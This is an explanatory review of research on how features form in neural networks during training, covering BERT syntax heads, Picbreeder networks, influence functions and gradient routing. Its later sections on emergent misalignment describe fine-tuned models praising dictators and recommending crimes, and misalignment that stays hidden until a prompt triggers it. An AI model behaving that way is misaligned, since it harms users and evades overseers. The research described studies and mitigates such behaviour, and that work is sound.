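In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They linked tokens with similar susceptibilities and searched for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. They found 510 groups, including one for squared variables in mathematics and another for commas in lists of email addresses. Their theory explains such groups by showing that tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities.

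The groups found by measuring susceptibilities remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and about half matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. This makes it unlikely that the groups are accidents of one small model. But the analysis covered only finished models, so it doesn't show when the groups formed. Applying it to many checkpoints of a large model would take a lot of computation, because each component needs its own set of samples.

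### Do the estimates measure λ?

The theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is probably not at one. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) acknowledges this and uses the estimator anyway, as most of this work does. The results also depend on the sampler's settings. λ can't be negative, but Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at some very flat points and would have had to tune the settings further to avoid them. Baker and colleagues say that sampling quality is the main limitation of their method.

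*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), the most thorough test in a larger model, raises more serious doubts. It covers all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained weights. Keeping the samples close enough to those weights to preserve the predictions made the estimate depend on that restriction instead of on the loss.

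Ji and colleagues therefore sampled only where the predictions barely changed. They compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit, made up of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs, which they had identified separately by intervening on the model. Within the sampled region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. In one typical comparison, terms beyond the second derivative changed the estimate by about 0.03 percent. So at this scale, the estimate measured little more than ordinary curvature, and the difference between w² and w⁴ hardly mattered.

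Changes in a component's total curvature between checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's ablation effect with the median effect across the model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual components. But changes in this count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in the ablation effect for the components of the bracket circuit.

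The unrestricted sampler did track one development that none of the local measures captured: the model learning to represent the distance to the last open bracket. Estimates from such samplers may therefore be useful for tracking development even when they don't measure the theory's λ.

These results come from one model and one artificial task, so they don't overturn the findings in smaller transformers, but they make it risky to assume that the method will scale. At the final checkpoint, the component rankings from the estimated λ and from ablation had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets and 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

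## What can a finished network tell us about how its features arose?

Most interpretability researchers study a network only after its training has ended. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, calls this habit "interpretability creationism" in her 2023 essay of the same name in The Gradient. She argues that a structure can look important in a finished network even though the network doesn't need it. Researchers who never look at training may then invent a plausible purpose for it.

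### Side effects and remnants

Saphra borrows two ideas from evolutionary biology. A side effect is a structure that arises during training even though the network never needs it. A remnant, like the human tailbone, was useful at an earlier stage but no longer has a function.

Ablation, which seems the obvious test for both, can make a remnant look essential, even though removing a useless part should do no harm. Saphra explains how in a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. Suppose an attention head that was useful early in training still adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later component now subtracts 3 points. The two cancel, and the right answer leads by 2 points for other reasons. If we ablate only the head, the later component still subtracts its 3 points, so the right answer falls 1 point behind. If we ablate both, it leads by 2 again.

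The loss alone would not remove such a pair, because weakening one component changes the output and weakening both equally leaves the loss unchanged. Weight decay would shrink them together, so such remnants should last longer when weight decay is weak.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar finding in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region impaired it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had also disturbed downstream circuits.

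Ablation can also make a structure look unimportant even though training depended on it. Saphra compares such a structure to webbing that lets an animal glide before its descendants evolve wings. The extra induction heads in the small transformers that learned to copy labels are probably an example, because they sped up learning but were hardly needed afterwards.

In image classifiers, a better-studied case, some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Researchers found that ablating these neurons in finished networks does little harm, even though they look like exactly what a classifier needs. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in early and intermediate layers, this selectivity rises sharply in the first few epochs and soon falls. Ablating the selective neurons does much more damage during the early peak than later. The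 paper concludes that they help the network train successfully and that those in the finished network are a remnant of early training.

In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra cites another result, in which networks performed better when researchers prevented them from developing highly selective neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that selectivity helps training, unless the effect of suppressing selectivity depends on when and how strongly researchers do it. Both results suggest that the finished network needs these neurons less than their neat responses imply.

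### Three kinds of evidence, before and after training ends

In the essay on the prinia, Saphra sorts the evidence that a structure matters into three kinds. Observational evidence comes from noticing a structure and a behaviour together. Correlational evidence comes from comparing many models to see whether those with more of the structure also show more of the behaviour. Causal evidence comes from changing the structure to see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can collect each kind from finished models or from models in training.

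The prinia is an African bird whose egg markings differ from one female to the next. European naturalists, who had only looked at the eggs, assumed the markings were camouflage. The evidence now favours the explanation that a prinia uses them to tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Some of the best evidence comes from change over time, since birds with intricate egg markings gradually lose them after spreading to islands without such parasites.

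Saphra's main example from AI is BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads follow grammatical relations. In "the bird builds nests", one head might attend from "builds" to its subject, "bird", and another from "builds" to its object, "nests". Researchers could support the claim that these heads help BERT with grammar in six ways:

| Evidence | From finished models | From training |
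|---|---|---|
| Observational | The model has such heads and is good at grammar | The heads form shortly before grammar improves |
| Correlational | Models whose heads follow grammar more closely are better at it | Runs in which the heads form earlier also learn grammar earlier |
| Causal | Removing the heads makes grammar worse | Preventing the heads from forming keeps grammar from improving |

In 2019, one research group observed the heads in a finished model, and another found that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. These findings are two of the three kinds of evidence from finished models. But the heads could still have been left over from earlier in training, with the rest of the network having developed to depend on them.

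### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, looked for the missing evidence. They measured how often the model's best-suited heads pick out the word that each word grammatically depends on. To test grammar itself, they gave the model pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and counted how often it rated the correct one as more likely, which would happen 50 percent of the time by guessing.

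Across 25 finished models trained with different seeds, those whose heads followed grammar more closely were not clearly better at grammar and did not have a lower loss. This may be because the models were too similar. If every model has enough of these heads, small differences between models may have no visible effect.

Measurements made during training were more informative. In three runs with different seeds, the heads' match with grammar rose abruptly at about 20,000 steps and then levelled off. Scores on the grammar test began to climb right afterwards, and the loss fell steeply from about 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The researchers found the same abrupt changes with continuous measures, which matters because measures that count answers as either right or wrong can make gradual progress look sudden.

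The order of events suggests that the heads helped grammar to develop, but both could have followed from some third change. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between words i and j. A positive λ penalises attention between related words, and a negative λ rewards it. With λ = 0.001, the penalty for a passage with 400 such pairs and an average γ of 0.5 would add 0.2 to the loss.

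Rewarding this attention made the heads form earlier, and grammar also improved earlier. Penalising it throughout training prevented the abrupt rise in both. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

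This is good evidence that syntactic attention affects how grammar develops, and no test on a finished model could have provided it. But Chen and colleagues go too far in calling this attention necessary for grammatical ability. The penalised model still scored 67 percent, keeping about 70 percent of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the required information.

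Besides removing a stage of development, the penalty discourages every head from attending to related words, which are often the ones that matter most for filling a gap. The penalised model may therefore do badly at grammar partly because it has trouble collecting the information.

Lifting the penalty partway through training avoids some of this difficulty, because the model then trains on the ordinary loss. The heads still formed, and sooner than usual, if the penalty was lifted early, but the abrupt rise never came if it was lifted much later. Between these two points, at about 6,000 steps, the loss of the penalised models had dropped as they learned some other strategy that relied less on nearby related words. A model that had already learned this strategy did not go on to develop the heads in the usual way. Lifting the penalty during that drop gave the worst results on every measure.

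Syntactic attention seems to support grammar but also to compete with another strategy. This may be why briefly penalizing it early in training slightly lowered the loss, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The late-released BERT models ended up with different attention from ordinary ones even though both kinds finished training on the same loss. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, that two networks can produce the same output for every possible input and still differ radically inside, depending on how they came about.

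Each of their networks draws one picture. The input is a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and the output is the pixel's colour. Because the inputs cover a flat square, the researchers can also display any hidden neuron's activation over all possible inputs as a picture. This gives a complete view of what each neuron does, which nobody can get for a language model.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures generated by neural networks. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents for the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. After many generations, visitors arrived at a picture of a skull, which no one had set as a goal. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient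 descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

The two skulls look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons form a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture.

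Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it computes what should be one thing in several separate places, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. Their ideal is a unified and factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent parts don't affect each other.

A small example shows why fracture matters even when the output is perfect. Suppose a network must compute 2|x|. A unified network first computes s = |x| and then multiplies it by a weight c = 2. A fractured one computes

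a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x)

with a = b = 2. The outputs agree for every x. But if we change c to 3, both sides of the graph become steeper, while changing a to 3 affects only the right side. Now suppose we train just these weights on one new example, x = 1 with a target of 3. The unified network learns to answer 3 for x = −1 as well, but the fractured one still answers 2.

The order in which features appeared may explain why breeding led to the more unified network. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent trained directly on the finished picture, and nothing in the loss rewarded the network for computing the two sides together. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that unified solutions are rare among the networks that solve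 a given problem, so a search that only checks the output is unlikely to find one.

This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two networks differ in their learning algorithm, in whether the network could grow, and in whether people chose what to keep. An earlier study gives some evidence that people's choices matter. When the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, it produced significantly larger networks than the originals. The extra size may be a sign of fracture, but it isn't a direct measure of it.

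A later experiment replaced the human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports that the resulting networks were less fractured than those trained by gradient descent, but not so neatly factored that single features opened an eye or closed a mouth. The paper notes that the choice of algorithm is still a possible explanation, and that its skull differed from the original. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second loss, meant to make gradient descent learn regular activation patterns like those in Picbreeder networks. If such a loss can produce unified networks, breeding isn't necessary for them.

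Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network only looks disorderly because they inspected it neuron by neuron. The contrast remained when they tried another set of directions and when they changed the weights along random directions, and they found it for two other pictures as well. However, all the pictures come from a site where people kept whatever they found interesting, and each network learned a single picture. These experiments don't show whether a network trained on thousands of skulls would learn that skulls are symmetric.

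The evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals each time. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. But a single addition mechanism would make the same mistake if it received a poorer signal from the words for birds. GPT-4 got such sums right, and Kumar and colleagues reply that it could still be fractured inside. That is possible, but if mistakes count as evidence for the hypothesis and correct answers don't count against it, the only way to test it is to examine the model's internals.

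### When the finished network is enough

Some questions about a network can be answered without knowing its history. Saphra herself says that researchers can tell from a finished model that certain neurons respond to certain properties, just as people knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution. More generally, two networks with identical weights will behave identically, even if their pasts were completely different. With plain gradient descent, they will also learn identically from the same data, because each update depends only on the current weights and the data. Adam's updates also depend on running averages of recent gradients.

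Training history can therefore affect a finished network's behaviour only through its weights. In the 2|x| example, we could tell from the weights alone which network would learn the new slope on both sides. We need a model's origins to explain why it came to work as it does, but not to explain what makes it work now, so Saphra is only partly right when she tells Quanta Magazine that without them "you don't understand why anything works". In practice, nobody can work out everything that makes a large model work from its weights, and knowing its history can help us choose which of several explanations to test.

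A widely used style of interpretability research asks only about the present. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four requirements. Its explanations must:

- be about the neural network itself, not the larger software system that uses it
- refer to things that really exist in the network, not just to convenient fictions
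- trace a chain of causes from input to output without gaps
- be open to refutation by a test

Nothing in this list concerns training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also contrast such explanations with explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. "The network has a wheel detector because it helps to recognise cars" is also an explanation by purpose. Unless someone shows how that usefulness shaped the weights, it explains neither how the detector interacts with other features nor how it formed.

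They would judge an explanation by whether it gives the right activations at each layer as well as the right output. By this standard, an explanation that fits the bred skull network would fail for the trained one. This requirement is useful, but it assumes that a network has one correct explanation of this kind, which philosophers of interpretability dispute.

Their tests of whether an activation pattern represents something also need only the finished network. For a wheel direction, the pattern must carry information about wheels, the network must use that information, and inserting the pattern into the activations for a photograph without wheels must make the network more likely to act as if the photograph contained wheels. The cancelling pair of components shows that the second test can mislead, because removing a remnant can do harm. But ablating both components would expose the mistake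 without any checkpoints from training. Checkpoints aren't needed to test whether a structure is idle now, although calling it a remnant also makes a claim about how it arose.

How much detail an explanation needs depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while guarantees about a safety-critical system require a much more precise one. Biderman and colleagues, who want the field to study training, accept that companies benefit from explanations of why a model gave a particular output. They object that such an explanation covers one set of weights, whereas an explanation of the training process could apply to every model it produces.

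Knowing when and why an attention head arose isn't enough to tell us what it does at the end of training. For example, a head that formed just before copying improved may no longer help with copying. In the Pythia models, some heads took on a function and later lost it, while the model kept the corresponding ability.

Theories of how features form also need observations to explain, such as the waves that researchers found in trained modular-addition networks. Simon and colleagues hope that their mathematical theory of training will provide a rigorous foundation for work on AI safety, but they insist that it shouldn't try to describe everything, because such a theory would be as useless as a map the size of the world.

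Critics of the paper doubt that the theory will do much to help people understand a particular model. They object that it has mostly explained known facts, and that its main practical success, rules for adjusting training settings as networks grow, can also come from experiments or very simple models. The theory isn't meant to recover the algorithm that a given network has learned, so it can't replace an audit of that network. Another criticism is that the field needs a better theory of data, as shown by the difficulty of connecting this theory to the largest language models. That is partly right, since the statistics of text explain the ring of months well. But networks trained on the same modular addition data can learn different algorithms, depending on their architecture and starting weights, so a theory of data alone would not be enough.

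### Which claims need more than the final weights

A finished network is more useful for refuting an account of how its features formed than for confirming one. If a theory predicts that training will produce a wave of every frequency and the network has only five, the theory is wrong about that network. But if the network has the predicted features, another process could have produced them, as the kernel method did when it learned the waves without any neurons. A circuit's layout is also weak evidence of how it formed, as the induction circuit showed.

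Researchers need at least one earlier checkpoint, the untrained network, to show that training produced a feature. They need a series of checkpoints to show when the feature arose, whether it formed gradually, or what came before it. Only earlier checkpoints can reveal structures that have disappeared completely. Checkpoints are also the most direct evidence that a structure is a remnant, because they can show that the network used it earlier in training.

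Researchers need several runs with different seeds to support claims about what training usually produces or about correlations between a structure and a behaviour. Results from the 25 BERT models were inconclusive, but Biderman and colleagues describe a study that trained hundreds of small models and found correlations between attention patterns and how the models behaved on unfamiliar inputs. Dictionaries also vary with their own seeds, so a feature that seems to be missing from one run may still be present in the network.

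Even a comparison of several finished models can mislead without checkpoints from earlier in training. Saphra and her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers with many seeds and found that they fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped the runs in separate regions of the loss landscape, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. When they checked earlier stages of training, they found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some others moved to the cluster that generalised better.

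Researchers have to intervene in training before they can claim that one structure helped another to form, or that some property of the data produced a structure. They can penalise the first structure, as Chen and colleagues did, change the data, or hold one part of a circuit fixed while the rest learns. (In very simple networks, the equations of gradient flow can support such claims instead.) Interventions usually have other effects, so they need controls. For syntactic attention, one control would be to penalise the same amount of attention between words that are equally close together but grammatically unrelated. If the model's grammar suffered just as much, the damage would come from restricting attention in general rather than from losing the syntactic heads.

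## Can knowledge of feature formation predict or change what a model learns?

Interventions in training can show what caused a feature to form, and they might also keep a model from learning something harmful. Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of how well researchers understand training, each harder than the one before:

- Predict: forecast a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it begins.
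- Intervene: notice during a run that training is heading towards a bad result, and redirect it.
- Design: choose a property in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces it.

They warn that success at any of these doesn't prove understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good procedure by trying enough settings, without knowing why it works.

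### Forecasting loss and forecasting features

Developers can already predict a model's final loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget by fitting curves, called scaling laws, to earlier runs. Companies use these predictions to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong.

But we can learn little about any particular feature from a loss forecast, because a feature that helps on only a few tokens hardly changes the average loss. Theory can give more specific predictions for very simple networks. Before training a deep linear network, for example, we can use the singular values of the data to predict which modes it will learn first. Such predictions are rare for language models, although one equation uses the batch size and context length to predict when induction heads form.

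Researchers have had some success predicting when capabilities will emerge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Snell and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a task makes the capability for that task appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. This let them predict, using only small models, whether the capability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

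Memorisation has been harder to forecast. In 2023, Biderman and others tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise, using smaller models and partly trained checkpoints of the large one. The checkpoints gave better predictions than the smaller models, but the researchers judged the method insufficient, and the problem remains unsolved.

### Which examples caused this?

Data attribution is the search for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. A common tool, the influence function, estimates how some quantity M would change if one example counted slightly more in training. M could be the loss on a test sentence or a measure of what an attention head does. The influence of example z on M is

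−∇M · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's own loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss.

For example, suppose a model has one weight w and ten targets, with a loss of ½(w − y)² for each target y, averaged over the targets. Nine targets are 0 and one is 10, so w ends at their mean, 1. H is 1 and the gradient for the target of 10 is −9, so the influence of that example on w is 9. Removing it lowers its coefficient in the average loss from 0.1 to 0, so the formula predicts that w will fall by 0.9, to 0.1. The true answer is 0, and the estimate is slightly off because the formula describes very small changes.

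For a large network, H is too big to invert exactly, so researchers approximate it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses such an approximation to trace induction heads back to training examples.

The influence formula doesn't account for the order of the training examples, which can affect the result. Suppose w starts at 0 and we take one gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.5, on each of two examples, A with a target of 1 and B with a target of 0. If A comes first, w rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. If B comes first, w ends at 0.5. Without A, w would end at 0. A therefore contributes 0.25 when it comes first, but 0.375 on average over the two orders.

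Both numbers are correct, but we need 0.25 to explain this particular model and 0.375 to choose data for another run in random order. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse the two. The difference can be extreme when training has several possible outcomes. A training example might switch some runs from one algorithm to another and do the opposite just as often in other runs, so that it has a decisive effect on a single model but no effect on average.

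Training examples also affect one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment in which adding one person's private information made a model memorise about 7.5 times as much of other people's. Adding up the influence of individual examples may therefore badly mispredict the effect of removing many of them.

### Confining what a model learns to chosen weights

Researchers can influence where features form even if they can't predict which ones will form. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) label some of the training data and choose a region of the network to learn from it. On the labelled data, they multiply the gradients by a mask, usually 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The whole network still contributes to every prediction, but mainly the chosen region learns from the labelled data. They can delete that region after training.

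In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted these neurons, trained briefly on general text to repair the damage, and then retrained on two virology texts to see how easily the knowledge returned. The loss stayed 0.182 above its original level on virology texts, compared with 0.032 on general text. The increase on virology texts was still 0.171 when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the loss calculation, so the method had affected more than those tokens.

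Before the repair, deletion had raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on virology, so the deleted neurons clearly affected much more than virology. The final increase of 0.182 means that the probability the model gives the right token is typically only about 17 percent lower. The experiment is better evidence that routing concentrates knowledge in a region than that deletion removes a dangerous ability.

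A test on children's stories is more informative about how features form. In a model with 28 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing and deletion reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did.

They explain this by an effect they call absorption. Features that form in the region also reduce errors on unlabelled forest stories, so less error remains to make other neurons learn the same thing. This resembles the theory of dormant neurons, in which neurons affect each other through the error that remains. Absorption didn't occur in a rival design where the separate module wasn't used to predict unlabelled stories, which supports the explanation.

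Routing made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed. When every forest story had a label, a model trained without any of them withstood retraining better than a routed model. The results also depend heavily on the choice of data, region and mask.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to reduce the damage by masking the gradients of weights instead of activations. Masking an activation's gradient alters the updates to earlier layers and can let labelled data change weights outside the region. The newer method also switches off the removable weights when training on ordinary data, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses similar masks to confine memorised examples. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge already in a model into removable modules.

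### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This is known as emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 percent of its answers to a broader set of 48 were. When Betley's group presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

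One explanation is that the model already has features for the kind of person who is writing. Insecure code is evidence of a reckless or malicious author, so fine-tuning on it strengthens the features for such authors, which then affect answers on every subject. Another explanation is that updates for the narrow task happen to alter unrelated behaviour.

To test these explanations, Nadaf examined the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the differences in activation came from the description. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences. The directions from different areas overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared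 with less than 0.001 for random directions.

When Nadaf added these directions to the untouched model's activations, up to 45.4 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. So, at least in this model, fine-tuning didn't have to create the features for broad misbehaviour and probably strengthened existing ones. The activations of three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random changes. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on the same three subjects gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time.

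It is less clear when the features first formed. Nadaf studied only a model that had been trained as an assistant, so either pretraining or the assistant training could have produced them. Extracting the directions from earlier checkpoints would help settle this. Nadaf cites work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that traces such directions back into pretraining.

Other results suggest that misalignment after fine-tuning depends partly on features the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the original model's activations on a test question with its average activation on the fine-tuning prompts. In all twelve settings, questions whose activations were closer to that average were more likely to get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that activations from before fine-tuning predict later alignment scores,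 even when the activations come from the pretrained model that preceded the assistant. These predictions are useful, but they mainly concern which questions will be affected and don't show how fine-tuning updates cause misalignment.

Nadaf's own insecure-code runs also complicate the explanation based on the author. Models from these runs gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained with the educational framing, so the original contrast between the two framings didn't appear in the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that rates depend on the data, model and training set-up, and that measurements must separate misalignment from a loss of ability.

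The simplest intervention, stopping fine-tuning early, requires no knowledge of features. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early usually avoided emergent misalignment while keeping over 90 percent of task performance. It failed when models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, because misalignment emerged early, as the models learned the task.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

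Casademunt and colleagues introduced a more targeted method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, the method replaces each activation vector h with

h − (h · v)v

If v = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Later layers receive no component along v, so the model can't reduce its loss by strengthening that component.

Nadaf reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold. But Casademunt and colleagues found their directions by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so they needed a model that had already become misaligned.

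Nadaf instead used the persona directions found in the original model. In a fine-tuning run that normally led to 27.7 percent misaligned answers, removing these directions throughout training reduced the rate to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Removing the persona directions only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36 percent of the misalignment. Testing only the finished model would therefore have underestimated how much the misalignment depended on these directions while it was forming.

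The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. It is therefore unclear whether the method removed misalignment or the more general ability to portray a bad character.

Nadaf also tried blocking weight updates along the same directions, and misalignment hardly changed (26.6 percent compared with 26.7). The updated weights might produce activity in other directions that later layers convert into the persona directions. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, which makes them harder to compare. Still, we evidently can't tell which weight changes will strengthen a feature just from knowing its direction.

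Softer methods have failed in a similar way. Nadaf describes how Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Runjin Chen and colleagues penalised a trait's direction, which failed because the model learned other directions for the trait.

### Adding a direction so that the model need not learn it

The same group proposed a method in 2025 that adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference between a model's average activations on responses that show a trait, such as malice, and on responses that don't. With the vector added, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data.

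Suppose fitting the data requires an activation of 2 along the persona vector, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches it a shift of 2, which remains after training. If researchers add 2 along the vector during training, the model has no shift to learn, and its activation returns to 0 when they stop. If they subtract 1 during training, the model has to learn a shift of 3, which leaves a larger unwanted shift than ordinary fine-tuning does.

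*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that personality changes during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the persona vectors, and that adding the vectors limited how much of a trait the model acquired. Researchers could also use the vectors before training to identify data likely to induce the trait.

Nadaf describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misaligned persona vector while fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters. This raised the misalignment rate from 24 to 51 percent, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the model learned to compensate for the subtraction, but they ran each condition with only one seed.

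Adding a persona vector during training may also prevent the model from learning something useful in the data that requires the same shift. The model would then lack it once the researchers stop adding the vector.

A related method, inoculation prompting, adds a prompt to the training data that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising. In Nadaf's model, such a prompt weakened the first update's push towards misalignment, but Nadaf didn't follow training to the end. Nadaf also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues showing that common interventions can hide misalignment until a prompt triggers it, so a low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions isn't enough to show that an intervention worked.

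### Choosing data to produce a structure

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues that training data determine a model's internal structure, which in turn determines its behaviour, so aligning a model is a matter of choosing the right data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, test this idea with susceptibilities, which measure how internal structure responds to small changes in the data. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the structure by dμ = χ dh. They work backwards from the change they want:

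dh = χ⁺ dμ

The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. Suppose two examples have susceptibilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and we want to raise a structural measure by 1. The pseudo-inverse gives weights of 3 and 1, since 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to the circuit, then trained four models at each of several weightings of those tokens in the loss. Induction heads almost never formed when the weight was zero, and formed earlier when it was two or four times the usual value. Ordinary models usually had one induction head, while those with quadruple weight often had three. The direction of the effect isn't surprising, because many of these tokens complete repeated patterns.

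In their second, harder task, small transformers learned to recognise properly nested brackets, such as "(())". The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The networks scored an average of 0.310 on the missing strings, where a score near 1 meant that a network checked the nesting and a score near 0 meant that it counted.

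To favour one of two algorithms, the researchers tried to raise the local learning coefficient, λ, of the other. They assumed, without proof, that gradient descent favours a lower λ, as Bayesian inference does. They estimated how each training example affected λ for each algorithm, then generated more examples of the kinds whose effects differed most between the two.

Some of the new strings were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". Both algorithms reject these strings, so training on them doesn't directly favor either one. All 100 networks trained with them still learned to count, with an average score of 0.004. Training with other strings, which had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, raised the average to 0.497, so more networks learned to check nesting.

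This is good evidence that researchers can use data to choose which algorithm a network learns, at least if the network is small. But the strings with almost equal numbers, which were meant to raise λ for counting, lowered it for both algorithms, and much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes small changes. The strings still moved training in the intended direction even though the prediction behind them was wrong, which illustrates why Biderman and colleagues don't treat successful design as proof of understanding.

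With larger models, researchers have selected training data to keep models from learning something, rather than to produce a chosen circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the Deep Ignorance project, which removed text related to biological hazards from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't acquire this knowledge, and it was difficult to teach them later by fine-tuning. This result is useful, but it didn't require knowing which features the text would have produced.

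Even a simple statistical property can be hard to train into a model. Suppose a developer wants an image generator's pictures of each profession to include the same proportion of women as the profession itself. Biderman and colleagues report that matching those proportions in the training data isn't enough, and that no current training method reliably produces the intended proportions in the images.
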